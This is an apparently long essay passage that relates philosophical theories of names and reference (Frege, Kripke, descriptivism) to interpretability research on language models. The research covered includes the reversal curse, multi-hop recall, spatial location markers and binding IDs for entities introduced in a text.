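Swapping one expression for the other can make some true sentences false. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) imagine a neighbour of Gagarin's who thinks the Earth is flat and doesn't know he has been to space. She would like to meet him for dinner but has no interest in meeting the first person in space, so "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" is true but becomes false if the description replaces his name. Philosophers call such contexts *referentially opaque*. "She met Yuri Gagarin" is *transparent*, because anyone who met Gagarin met the first person in space, whether they knew it or not.

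Frege explained this by proposing that after a verb like "believes", an expression stands for its usual sense instead of its usual referent. A model needs to make a similar distinction, because it couldn't make sense of the neighbour's beliefs if it represented "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space" in exactly the same way. It also needs to connect the two expressions to work out whom she had met.

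Wu and colleagues looked for this distinction in GPT-2 XL and in BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model that reads text in both directions. They built pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used a name or a description, and chose names and descriptions that the model could already link. A probe then judged, from one vector per sentence, whether the two sentences were equivalent. It was right every time with short sentences, but it could do this from the verb alone, since "wants" makes a context opaque and "speaks" doesn't.

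The researchers therefore joined two clauses, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin". Replacing "Lao" with "the official language of Laos" gives an equivalent sentence, but replacing "Yuri Gagarin" with "the first person in space" does not. Both verbs now appear in every sentence, so the probe can succeed only by detecting which verb applies to the replaced phrase. Its accuracy dropped to 50.4% for GPT-2 XL and 51.0% for BERT-large, about the same as guessing. The researchers also compared the sentence vectors directly, without a probe, and found that equivalent pairs were no more alike than non-equivalent ones.

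The probe used only one vector per sentence and compared the two in a simple way, so the models may have held the information elsewhere. Wu and colleagues also suspect that people without instructions would call many of the opaque pairs equivalent, and their further experiments suggest that models can learn the distinction from labelled examples. Most importantly, the models date from 2018 and 2019, so their failure is weak evidence about current ones. It is still a good test for any theory of how a model represents Gagarin, because the model has to connect the two expressions without merging them.

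### Learning a fact in one direction

Ordinary training, like ROME's edits to the Eiffel Tower, can teach a model a fact in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities and gave each one a single description, such as "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" for Daphne Barrington. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each fact. For some celebrities the name always came before the description, and for others it always came after.

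| Order in training | Correct when the test used the same order | Correct when the test used the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly due to strict scoring, because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. When the name had come first in training, the model, given the description, assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the same set. This was true of both the 350-million-parameter and the 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3. Adding other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn the pattern, didn't help.

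Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named the right parent 79% of the time, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they gave it the parents' names and asked for the children, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though they counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success, and it couldn't name Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is more tentative, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what data GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to limit what it reveals about private individuals. But the Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming parents than children.

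GPT-4 can reverse the statement when it is in the prompt, so the difficulty lies in how training stores facts. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" rewards a model for predicting B after A, but never directly rewards it for predicting A after B. Berglund and colleagues suggest that each training step may add information about B to the model's representation of A without adding information about A to its representation of B.

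Daphne Barrington is a harder case for the descriptive view than Tom Cruise's mother. The model has learned almost nothing about her except that she directed one film, so a defender of the cluster theory can't say that her name stands for some other description. If her name were just short for that one, it would be strange that prompting the model with the description doesn't make the name more likely.

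Descriptivists can fairly reply, though, that their theory says a speaker who uses a name has a description in mind, and the model does produce the description from the name about half the time. The theory doesn't say that someone who hears the description will remember the name. People often know exactly which actor they mean but can't remember his name. The results count more directly against the idea that a model stores one record of each person, which it can retrieve using either the name or the description.

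### Getting the reversal to work

One remedy is to supply the missing direction in training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but chosen strings, such as names, left intact. The models did much better on reversed questions, but this doesn't show whether they had connected the two directions or had learned each fact twice.

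*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) shows that a standard transformer can learn to reverse facts under artificial conditions. Wang and Sun gave every entity its own input vector, with no name attached, and had the model predict entities instead of words. They trained it on many facts in both directions and on others in only one. On the missing directions, its mean reciprocal rank (where a correct answer scores 1 if ranked first, 1/2 if ranked second, and so on) reached 0.975. When they gave the same entities two-word names, such as a first name and surname, and trained the model to predict the words, its accuracy was 0%.

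They suggest two causes. The first is that a transformer uses its lower layers to represent an entity it has read about and its upper layers to represent an entity it is about to name, and nothing in training ensures that the two representations match. A person who reads about the city that held the 2024 Olympics and, separately, about the centre of the French Revolution connects both with Paris, but a model may end up with two unconnected representations.

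The second cause is interference between similar names. Suppose that an MLP produces the vectors for two people, a and b, and that α and β are the activity patterns that their names cause in its neurons. One training step with learning rate η then changes the vector for a by

change in a = −η(α·α)g_a − η(α·β)g_b

where −g_a and −g_b are the directions in which each vector ought to move. If α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), then α·α is 2 and α·β is 1. The vector for a moves in its own direction, but also half as strongly in the direction meant for b, simply because the names have a neuron in common.

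Wang and Sun addressed the first problem by training a model to predict the next entity's internal vector, and the second by adding a layer that gives each name almost its own storage slot. Both changes improved reversal considerably, but the researchers had to know in advance where the entity vectors would form. The extra layer would help a model with Daphne Barrington, but, as they point out, it would interfere when one thing has several names, as with Hesperus and Phosphorus.

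### The wife of Alice's husband

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only the training data, adding statements that seem to contain no information, for example that the name of Alice is Alice. They proved that such statements can make a very simple one-layer transformer learn reversed facts it has never seen.

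A case with one couple shows the idea, leaving out the words for the relations. The model's knowledge is a matrix M with a column for each name it reads and a row for each name it might write:

| | Reads "Alice" | Reads "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "Alice" | 1 | x |
| Writes "Bob" | 1 | 1 |

The 1 in the lower left stands for "Alice's husband is Bob", and the other two stand for the empty statements about Alice and Bob. The reverse fact, x, is not in the training data. Under the paper's assumptions, training favours the matrix with the smallest *nuclear norm*, which for a 2 × 2 matrix is

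√(sum of the squared entries + 2|det M|)

If x is 0, this is √(3 + 2) = 2.24, and if x is 1, it is √(4 + 0) = 2, so the smaller solution includes the reverse fact. Without the empty statements, the diagonal entries need not be 1, and the smallest matrix has zeros everywhere except for the forward fact.

In a real model, Llama-3.2-1B, the plain statements did not help. After training on them, the model often answered that Bob's wife was Bob. Ma and colleagues had more success when they rephrased the statement about Alice as "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice". They also trained the model on the facts that the name of Alice's husband is Bob and that the name of Bob is Bob. When asked for the wife of Bob, it answered correctly nearly 50% of the time, compared with almost never after training on the forward facts alone.

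This comes close to testing whether a name can take the place of a description. "Alice's husband" is a description of Bob, and the model has learned who the wife of Alice's husband is. To answer the question about Bob, it has to apply that fact to his name. It managed this for about half of the couples, but accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers and 10% when the names had three tokens. The number of tokens in Bob's name shouldn't matter so much if the model has already worked out who he is.

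A model may also answer reversed questions without having linked the two directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words, which can require them to predict a name from a description that follows it. On reversed questions about invented celebrities like Berglund's, BERT-large answered 86.4% correctly, and Google's Gemma-3 4B, trained with a related method, answered 45.0%. When the researchers never hid the names, so that the models never had to predict them, both scores fell to zero.

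They then compared the models' MLP activity just before the models answered "A is …" and the reversed question. The two patterns remained far apart. A probe also couldn't tell the change in activity between a fact and its reverse from the change between that fact and another one. In Gemma the probe failed even when the other fact was unrelated, while in BERT it failed only when the other fact was about the same entity. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store each direction as a separate entry. Their evidence is limited to linear relationships, and we would expect some distance between the patterns because they measured activity just before the model gave two different answers. A shared record of Daphne Barrington would be more likely to show up earlier, at the end of her name and at the end of her description.

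### The singer of "Superstition"

A model may be able to use a description without writing the name. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", it could work out that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then recall that his mother was Lula. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for both steps in Llama-2 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. To measure how well a model had recalled the person, they took the vector at the end of the description, treated it as though it came from the last layer, and calculated the log-probability it gave to the first token of the correct name, such as "Stevie".

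They then compared pairs of prompts, for instance one with "Superstition" and one with "Thriller", by a different singer. In the smallest model, "Stevie" scored higher with the right song in up to 71% of cases, where 50% would be chance, and the larger models did better. However, the 71% comes from the last layer, where the score is just the probability that the next word will be "Stevie", so it may reflect what the model would write after the song title more than which person it represents. When they kept the song and changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist", the effect was weaker, peaking at 63% in layer 20 of 32, but this objection doesn't apply to it.

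For the second step, they altered the vector to strengthen the model's recall of Stevie Wonder and checked whether its answer moved towards the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in about 60% of cases. Both steps succeeded in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Results varied widely by question type, and for up to 23% of types the figure was above 80%. Larger models were better at the first step but hardly any better at the second.

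A model could answer correctly without identifying the singer. It might have learned a direct association between "Superstition" and Lula, or it might guess the answer from the rest of the question. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) therefore excludes questions that a model could answer from only part of the text. It also requires models to answer immediately, because a model that first writes "The singer is Stevie Wonder" has replaced the description with the name and can use the name to find the answer.

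The two steps may fail to connect because the first one finishes too late. According to *Before the Word*, Biran and colleagues found in 2024 that models identify the unnamed entity in early layers but take the second step only in late ones. When they copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, the model corrected up to 66% of its wrong answers. This makes late identification a more likely reason that edits about Jeff Bezos don't carry over to "the founder of Amazon". It also suggests that a description can lead to much the same internal state as a name. The vector the model forms by the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" can apparently work in the same lookup as the vector for "Stevie Wonder", if it is available in an early enough layer.

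### From a description to a word

It would be more convincing to compare the two vectors directly. *Before the Word*, from November 2026, does this for 200 common nouns in three small models: Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini. Each model reads a description of an object that doesn't contain its name, followed by "This object is called". The study compares the vector at "called" with the vector at the end of the right name, and with the vectors for ten other names that are about equally familiar to the model. The score is again the mean reciprocal rank, for which random ordering would give

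(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11) / 11 = 0.27

At their best layers, the three models scored between 0.73 and 0.91, so the vector after a description resembles the vector after the matching name. Removing the directions most closely tied to the name barely lowered the scores, which suggests the similarity is not only a sign that the model is about to write the name.

The study also patched vectors from the description into a prompt with no description, to test whether they would make the model produce the name. Patching in the vectors of the whole description had a large effect, but that is almost the same as inserting the description itself. Patching in only the vector at "called" is more informative. Halfway through the layers, this vector made the right name only 6% to 16% more probable than a vector from an unrelated description did, and no more probable than a vector from a similar object's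 description did. Three quarters of the way through, it made the name about 2 to 70 times as probable as the similar object's vector did, depending on the model. The information needed to produce a particular name therefore seems to reach this position late.

A third method, Patchscopes, has the model itself describe a vector in words. Its scores stayed between 0.29 and 0.35, close to chance. It is unclear which method to trust, because the similarity test can pick up information that the model never uses, and Patchscopes can miss information that the model can't express in the new prompt.

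The study also bears on the problem of the forgotten name, because Phi-3-mini failed to name 39 of the objects but could still pick out the right description for each. The study matched 34 of these with objects the model did name. Similarity scores were about the same for the two groups (0.63 and 0.61), although patching worked less well for the objects the model couldn't name. This is weak evidence that a model can get most of the way from a description to a name and still not produce the word. If that also happens when models are asked to name people, some failures on reversed questions may be failures to produce the name rather than to identify the person.

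But these nouns, such as "teapot", stand for kinds of object rather than individuals. Anything that fits a good description of a teapot is a teapot, so a case like Schmidt's, in which the description fits one thing and the word refers to another, cannot arise. A descriptivist and a follower of Kripke could both accept that the model gets from a description of teapots to the word "teapot". The same test on "the first person in space" and "Yuri Gagarin" would be more relevant to names.

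### Where an object is, and its role in the question

The referent can also be an object in front of the model. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, studied questions such as whether a blue square is to the left or right of a green triangle. To answer, a model needs to know where the two objects are, and also which of them the question is about. They call the object that the question asks about the *target* and the other one the *reference*. (This "reference" is just a point of comparison and has nothing to do with Frege's.)

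The correct answer changes from "left" to "right" if the two objects swap places. It also changes if they stay where they are but swap roles in the question, which then asks where the triangle is relative to the square. A model that understands the task should get both versions right, but many don't. One version of LLaVA, which takes images and text, answered 89% of questions about photographs correctly. It got both versions right for 81% of the role changes and 78% of the location changes. Two of the language models in the study scored 50% on simple drawn scenes by nearly always answering "left" or "above", and never got both versions right.

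The researchers examined LLaVA, InternVL and Pixtral, which have 7 billion to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model either an image or a text description of the same scene. They also gave the text to the language model each one was built on. Using activation patching, they found that information about location starts out in the image or the description. In the middle layers it is at the words for the two objects in the question, and in the late layers it is at the last token, where the model answers.

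To isolate this information, they collected the vectors at many mentions of objects. From each vector they subtracted the average for objects of the same colour and shape, and then averaged what was left for each location:

marker for "left" = average of (vector − average for the same colour and shape), over objects on the left

They call the result a location ID. They could then move the square from left to right inside the model without changing the image or the question:

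new vector = old vector + α(marker for "right" − marker for "left")

At the same time, they moved the triangle the other way. The table shows how often this switched each model's answer at its best layer.

| Input | LLaVA | InternVL | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 75.0% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Text | 53.6% | 87.0% | 82.3% |
| Text, given to the underlying language model | 47.4% | 65.1% | 46.4% |

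Random changes of the same size had much less effect, and so did changes along the wrong axis, such as up and down when the question was about left and right. The markers therefore affect the answer, though less reliably when the scene is given as text. They don't determine it alone, because the same two locations have opposite answers when the roles are reversed.

The researchers found a second direction for the roles. They took the vector for an object when it was the target, subtracted the vector for the same object when it was the reference, and averaged the differences. They used questions with both word orders so that they weren't just measuring which object came first. Pushing the vectors the wrong way along this direction made the correct answer less likely, while pushing them the right way made the models more consistent on photographs, even though the direction came from drawings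 of coloured shapes. For example, when Pixtral worked from text, it got both versions of a role change right 65.7% of the time, up from 57.8%.

### Are these Frege's sense and reference?

In the workshop talk *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, Paperno (2026) interprets the two directions in Frege's terms. An object's location is a property of the referent. It changes when the object moves, but not when the question reverses the roles. The object's role belongs to the sense, the way the question presents the object. It changes with the question, but not when the objects move. Because researchers can read and alter location and role independently, Paperno sees the experiment as a successful test of Frege's idea that sense and reference are separable.

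This has some merit. The phrase "to the left of the triangle" describes the square by its position relative to the triangle, and the role direction encodes which object is described and which helps describe it. But location is a poor candidate for reference, because the senses of "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" differ in where and when the planet appears. "The object on the left" also describes the square by its location. The location marker might represent something true of the referent, as Paperno says, but it could equally be part of a description the model uses to pick out the referent.

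The role direction doesn't quite fit either, because reversing the roles doesn't give us two expressions for one referent, like "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus". "The square is left of the triangle" and "The triangle is left of the square" can't both be true, and the expression for the square is the same in each. A better pair would be "The square is left of the triangle" and "The triangle is right of the square", which describe the same arrangement. The role direction seems to serve a more ordinary purpose, like that of word order in distinguishing "Vera called Boris" from "Boris called Vera".

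The two directions are also separate partly because of how the researchers computed the role direction. They compared an object with itself in an unchanged scene, so the object's location cancels out. The interventions do show that a model uses both kinds of information, but they would show this for any two kinds of information that an answer depends on, whether or not one of them was a sense.

Changing the square's position inside the model could show which object the model represents, but the researchers scored only the answers about position. As with Miles Davis's instrument, those answers would be the same whether the model still represents the square or has switched to whatever is on the other side. A question about another visible property, such as size, could distinguish these cases.

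Paperno also proposes an experiment that is closer to Frege's puzzle because the referent stays the same while the expression changes. A model would complete a sentence about a red circle that is always in the same place in a scene with other objects. The model has to write "the red circle" if another object is a blue circle, but otherwise "the circle" is enough. Researchers could then find the layer where the red circle's position becomes readable and the layer where the model settles on "red" or "circle". If the position comes first, the model probably picks out an object and then chooses words to describe it. The model might also settle both together. Or it might produce a likely description without singling out an object, in which case the referent would be whatever the description happens to fit.

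## Ann loves pie: keeping apart people introduced in the text

To answer "What does Ann love?" after reading "Pete loves jam. Ann loves pie", a language model has to link Ann to pie rather than jam. Researchers call this *binding*. Recording only that the text mentions Pete, Ann, jam and pie isn't enough, because "Pete loves pie. Ann loves jam" mentions the same people and foods. The model also has no stored facts about this Pete or this Ann, so it can't look up the answer as it would the Eiffel Tower's location. The link comes from the text alone, so it can exist only in the activation vectors.

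### Matching tags for a person and a food

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model gives each person and that person's attribute a matching pair of tags, which they call a *binding ID*. The tags are vectors, and the model adds them to whatever else it holds at each token:

vector at "Pete" = Pete + p₁

vector at "jam" = jam + f₁

vector at "Ann" = Ann + p₂

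vector at "pie" = pie + f₂

Here "Pete" stands for the part of the vector that encodes the name, and "jam" for the part that encodes the food. The tags p₁ and f₁ can be different vectors, as long as the model can match them. For a question about Ann, the model finds p₂ at her name, retrieves the food tagged f₂, and answers "pie".

If this is right, exchanging the tags on the two foods should exchange the foods between the two people. Researchers can't observe a tag separately from the rest of the vector, but they can estimate the difference between two tags. They average the vectors at the second food over many texts and subtract the average for the first food. The foods themselves cancel out, which leaves

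d = f₂ − f₁

Adding d to the vector at "jam" gives jam + f₂, and subtracting it from the vector at "pie" gives pie + f₁. The model should then answer as though Pete loved pie and Ann loved jam.

Feng and Steinhardt mainly used countries instead of foods, as in "Alice lives in the capital city of France", and asked which city each person lives in. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B gave the answer that fits the original text.

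| Change to the vectors | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

Exchanging both pairs of tags restores the right answers because each person's tag again matches the tag on the right country. This is strong evidence that the model uses the tags, since making both exchanges would have caused more errors than making one if they had only disrupted the model in a general way.

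The vector at a food doesn't need to contain the name of the person who loves it. If we replace the vector at "jam" with the vector at "ham" from "Tim loves ham. Joe loves figs", the model should, on this account, answer that Pete loves ham, because the new vector contains "ham" and the tag for the first pair but nothing about Tim that affects the answer. The same replacement worked with countries. The researchers also altered the position information in the attention layers so that the two names appeared to have swapped places. The answers hardly changed, so the model doesn't match people with countries by checking where the tokens are when it reaches the question, since the tags are already part of the vectors by then.

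Tags from one kind of text also work in another. In texts about three people and their countries, the researchers replaced the tags with ones estimated from texts about people and foods. The model then answered correctly 80% of the time, compared with 88% with tags estimated from texts about countries and 31% with random directions. Guessing would give 33%. A tag therefore seems to encode mostly which pair in the text it belongs to, and little about countries or foods. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes such order markers, which don't depend on content, as a common finding.

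Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model, but not in every task. When a text assigns letters to answer options, such as "A: Negative", a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model stored the associated fact, the letter, directly in the vectors at the end of "Negative". Copying those vectors from a text with the letters swapped was almost enough to swap the model's answers.

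Binding IDs may develop because training texts contain so many different pairings. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". Exchanging the binding IDs switched the network's answer in only 23% of cases when the vocabulary had five words, but in nearly all cases when it was larger. With few words, a network can rely on rules about particular words. A network without attention developed the same kind of binding IDs, so they don't depend on the transformer's design.

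### Tags that are too close together

Binding IDs aren't a fixed set of separate symbols. Feng and Steinhardt took a text about two people and removed the difference between their binding IDs, which reduced the model's answers to guesses. They then added new IDs, made by mixing the differences between the first, second and third IDs in various proportions.

We can picture the mixtures as points on a plane, with the tag for the first pair at (0, 0) and the tag for the second at (1, 0). If Pete and jam get the point (0, 0) and Ann and pie get a point very close to it, the model confuses the two pairs and is right about half the time. If Ann and pie's point is further away, the model answers correctly. Points on the opposite side of (0, 0) from (1, 0) also work, although they don't correspond to any place in a list. Random directions outside this plane don't work as tags. The model therefore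 seems to reserve a small region of its activation space for binding, in which two tags work if they are far enough apart.

This could cause trouble in a long list, because more pairs would have to share the region. Feng and Steinhardt studied only two or three pairs at a time.

### Three ways to find the answer

With up to 20 groups in a text, order alone no longer explains the answers. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguish three mechanisms by what the model carries forward to the last token of the question:

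- The *positional* mechanism carries the place of the right sentence in the list.
- The *lexical* mechanism carries the word in the question, such as "Ann", and finds what the text links to it.
- The *reflexive* mechanism carries a pointer to the answer's own token.

In ordinary text, all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers wrote pairs of texts like these:

| Place | Text A | Text B |
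|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |

Text A ends with a question about what Tim loves (tea), and text B ends with one about what Ann loves (pie). The researchers save the vector at the last token of text B, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer, and copy it into the run on text A. The model's answer then depends on what the copied vector contains.

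| Mechanism | What the vector from text B carries | What it leads to in text A |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second place" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of them | nothing that changes the answer | tea |

A model that answers "pie" might have copied the finished answer from text B. To rule this out, the researchers changed Ann's food in text B to cod, which text A never mentions. If the copied vector contained the finished answer, the model would write "cod". It did so only when they copied the vector from one layer later. At the earlier layer, the vector must contain a pointer that works only if the text includes the word it points to.

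In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined most answers when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but only about 20% when it pointed to the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from a group close to the one it pointed to, as we would expect if the model represented position only approximately. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to one group precisely and make up for much of this imprecision.

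The researchers combined the three in a formula that gives each group i a score:

score(i) = positional weight × bell curve centred on the positional group + lexical weight, if i is the lexical group + reflexive weight, if i is the reflexive group

The positional signal's bell curve is wider in the middle of the list. In an example with invented numbers for text A, the positional signal adds 2 to jam, 1 each to its neighbours ale and pie, and nothing to tea. The lexical signal adds 3 to ale and the reflexive signal adds 2.5 to pie, so the totals are 4 for ale, 3.5 for pie, 2 for jam and 0 for tea. The model would most likely answer "ale", even though the positional signal is strongest for jam.

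For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the probabilities from this formula had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, where 1 means identical. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating all 20 groups as equally likely. For Qwen2.5-7B, the full formula scored 0.92 to 0.95. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture of mechanisms in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, but the similarity scores come only from Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5-7B.

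### Why a name can't contain what comes later

Which mechanism helps most depends on whether the answer comes early or late in its sentence, because a word can't attend to later words. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" is the same whether the next words are "loves tea" or "loves ham", but the vector at "tea" can contain information about Tim.

This makes "What does Tim love?" easy to answer lexically. The model can look for a later token that carries information about Tim, and it finds "tea". "Who loves tea?" is harder, because nothing at "Tim" shows that he loves tea. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model solves this in steps:

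1. At "tea", attention collects a pointer to the token "Tim".
2. When the question mentions tea, attention copies the pointer from the earlier "tea" to the one in the question, and then to the last token.
3. The pointer leads attention back to "Tim", and the model writes the name.

The fitted formula is consistent with this. When the answer came first in its group, removing the reflexive part lowered the similarity from 0.95 to 0.69, while removing the lexical part lowered it only to 0.94. When the answer came last, the lexical part mattered much more than the reflexive part.

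The constraint also affects how to interpret a failed probe. A probe on the vector at "Tim" can't find "tea", but the vector can still play a part in the binding by containing an address that a later token links to tea, as Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) point out in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*. A researcher who wants to read everything the text has stated about Tim should look at later tokens. Even those vectors may not concern only Tim, since *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that the vector at a single token can represent both the current entity and the previous one.

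Later tokens often contain less about an entity than we might expect. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) stopped the final token from attending to an entity's name, so that only the surrounding words were available. Those words had helped attention find the name, but they generally didn't contain enough for the model to reproduce it unless they stated correct facts about the entity. This fits the idea that other words in the text often hold a pointer to the name rather than a copy. If the text has only just introduced Ann, "loves pie" can't replace access to her name, because the model has no stored facts that link the description to it.

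### Counting facts instead of people

The order markers seem to number people, but they could instead number facts, because in most of these texts the second person is also the subject of the second fact. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) separates these possibilities with lists of four facts that begin, for example, "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third person but the subject of the second fact.

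Zhou examines the vector at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, and describes it as a sum:

vector after the question = part shared by all questions about this text + address of the fact + remainder

Changing the question from the first fact to the second doesn't change the shared part, so the average change over many texts is close to address₂ − address₁. If the addresses are the same in every text, adding this difference should also change the model's answer in a new text. For example, if a list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth" and the question is about Petra, the model should answer "amaranth".

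In new lists of four facts, this method produced the intended answer 84% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random directions almost never did. When Zhou computed the difference from the questions without the facts, it never produced the intended answer, so the vector doesn't just record which name the question contains.

In 96% to 99% of cases involving people like Carol, depending on the model, the vector after the question was closer to the address for the person's fact than to the address for their place among the names. The steering experiment gave the same result. A difference chosen by the order of facts produced the intended answer 65% of the time in Qwen, 34% in Gemma and 12% in Llama, while a difference chosen by the order of names never did in any of the three models.

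The addresses also help to explain why models confuse items in the middle of a list. In lists of up to eight facts, neighbouring addresses are closer together later in the list, and the first address is the easiest to reach. Steering reaches an address more reliably the further it is from its nearest neighbour, and this distance accounts for 82% of the variation in reliability within models. Feng and Steinhardt found the same kind of confusion when they moved two tags close together by hand.

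### Limits on the number of pairs

Ravulapalli and Chadha measured how many pairs of entities and tasks a model can keep apart. They gave the model a list that assigned a one-word task to each entity, then asked for one entity's task. They defined capacity as the smallest number of pairs at which accuracy falls below halfway between chance and the model's accuracy with a single pair. Across 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, capacity ranged from 3 to 24, the most the test could measure. The median was 3 for models trained with methods from before 2023 and 16 for those trained with newer methods. All 29 are small by current standards, so we can't infer from these results how many people a leading model can follow.

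A separate set of finer measurements, on 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, gave a rough scaling law:

capacity ∝ (number of parameters)^0.82

Doubling the number of parameters then multiplies capacity by about 1.8. The fit is loose, and the models come from only four families.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether overlap between the entities' vectors, which superposition would produce, could explain the errors on individual questions in seven models. A pair's place in the list predicted errors moderately well, and the overlap added almost nothing to the prediction. The errors therefore seem to result from where the text mentions people rather than from similar representations of their names.

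This may depend on a model's design. Many models use *rotary position encoding*, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. Newer models often have a mixed design, which varies this encoding between layers or leaves it out of the layers that attend to the whole text. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the experiment with paired texts on 22 models. The positional mechanism was the most common of the three in all 13 models with standard rotary encoding in every layer. In the nine models with a mixed design, the most common was either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism. The positional mechanism's share ranged from 65% in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4.

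These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that other researchers had trained identically except for the attention design. Removing position encoding from the layers that attend to the whole text roughly halved the ratio of positional answers to the other two kinds, from 0.30 to 0.14. The accuracy of a probe for a group's place in the list fell from 95% to 83%, while a probe for the word linked to the answer stayed at 99%. All these small models already gave mostly lexical answers on the task, so the change strengthened an existing tendency.

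Relying on words makes it harder to distinguish similar ones. In one test, each value in a long text had a key made of four words, such as "daughter-others-prop-sudo". When the keys shared two words, the model with standard encoding found the right value 85% of the time and the one with the mixed design 57%. A model with the mixed design might therefore be more likely to confuse two characters with similar names, even if the text introduces them far apart. The mixed design did better than standard encoding when the task was to return several values.

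### Is "the second person mentioned" a description?

Suppose that a text reads "A woman ordered pie. Another woman ordered pie." The two women have the same recorded attributes, but their binding IDs should differ. A network would need this extra difference to keep two identical white mugs apart. Feng and Steinhardt came close to testing such a case with texts like "Carol from Italy likes arts. Carol from Japan likes hunting." Swapping the binding IDs swapped the hobbies in nearly every case, although both people have the same name. The Carols come from different countries, so their descriptions aren't identical, but the binding IDs work without a difference in names. This seems to favour the view that a model tracks people with labels rather than descriptions.

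A descriptivist can reply that "the second woman mentioned" is a description that fits exactly one woman. People often identify things this way, as when they write "the latter". If we add order of mention to the facts about each woman, those facts may be enough to recover her vector.

That reply works better as an account of how a name's referent is fixed than of what the name means. If the two sentences about Pete and Ann had been reversed, Ann would have been mentioned first, but she would still have been Ann. Zhou's measurements fit this distinction. When the two facts in a text swapped places, the difference between the vectors for the two questions nearly reversed direction, so the marker follows the position in the text rather than the person.

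The description "the person mentioned second" is also circular. It picks out Ann only if the second mention already refers to her, so order of mention can't explain what makes "Ann" the name of any particular person. Kripke found the same circularity in "the man to whom people attribute the proof". This isn't a problem for the model's task, which only requires matching a name with a food in the same text.

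The lexical mechanism weakens the claim that people are represented only by order. If the model identified the person in question only as "second", copying the vector from text B would always make it answer "jam". But it often answers "ale", which means that it has picked out Ann, even though she comes second in text B and first in the other text. On the label view, the name itself is the label, as in Mill's theory. A descriptivist can add another description, "the person with the name 'Ann'", and point out that the fitted formula adds up weighted points for each candidate, as the cluster theory's scoring rule does.

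The reflexive mechanism fits that picture less well. The model relies on the pointer most when it has to find a person, as with the question "Who loves pie?" The pointer leads to the token "Ann" and fails if the token isn't there. As far as the experiments show, it doesn't work by specifying a property that Ann has, so it is more like pointing at someone than describing them. But nobody has fully decoded the pointer, and the names within each text were all different. If a text contained two Anns, the pointer might lead to the right one or to either of them. If it led to either, it would be little more than the description "the person with the name 'Ann'".

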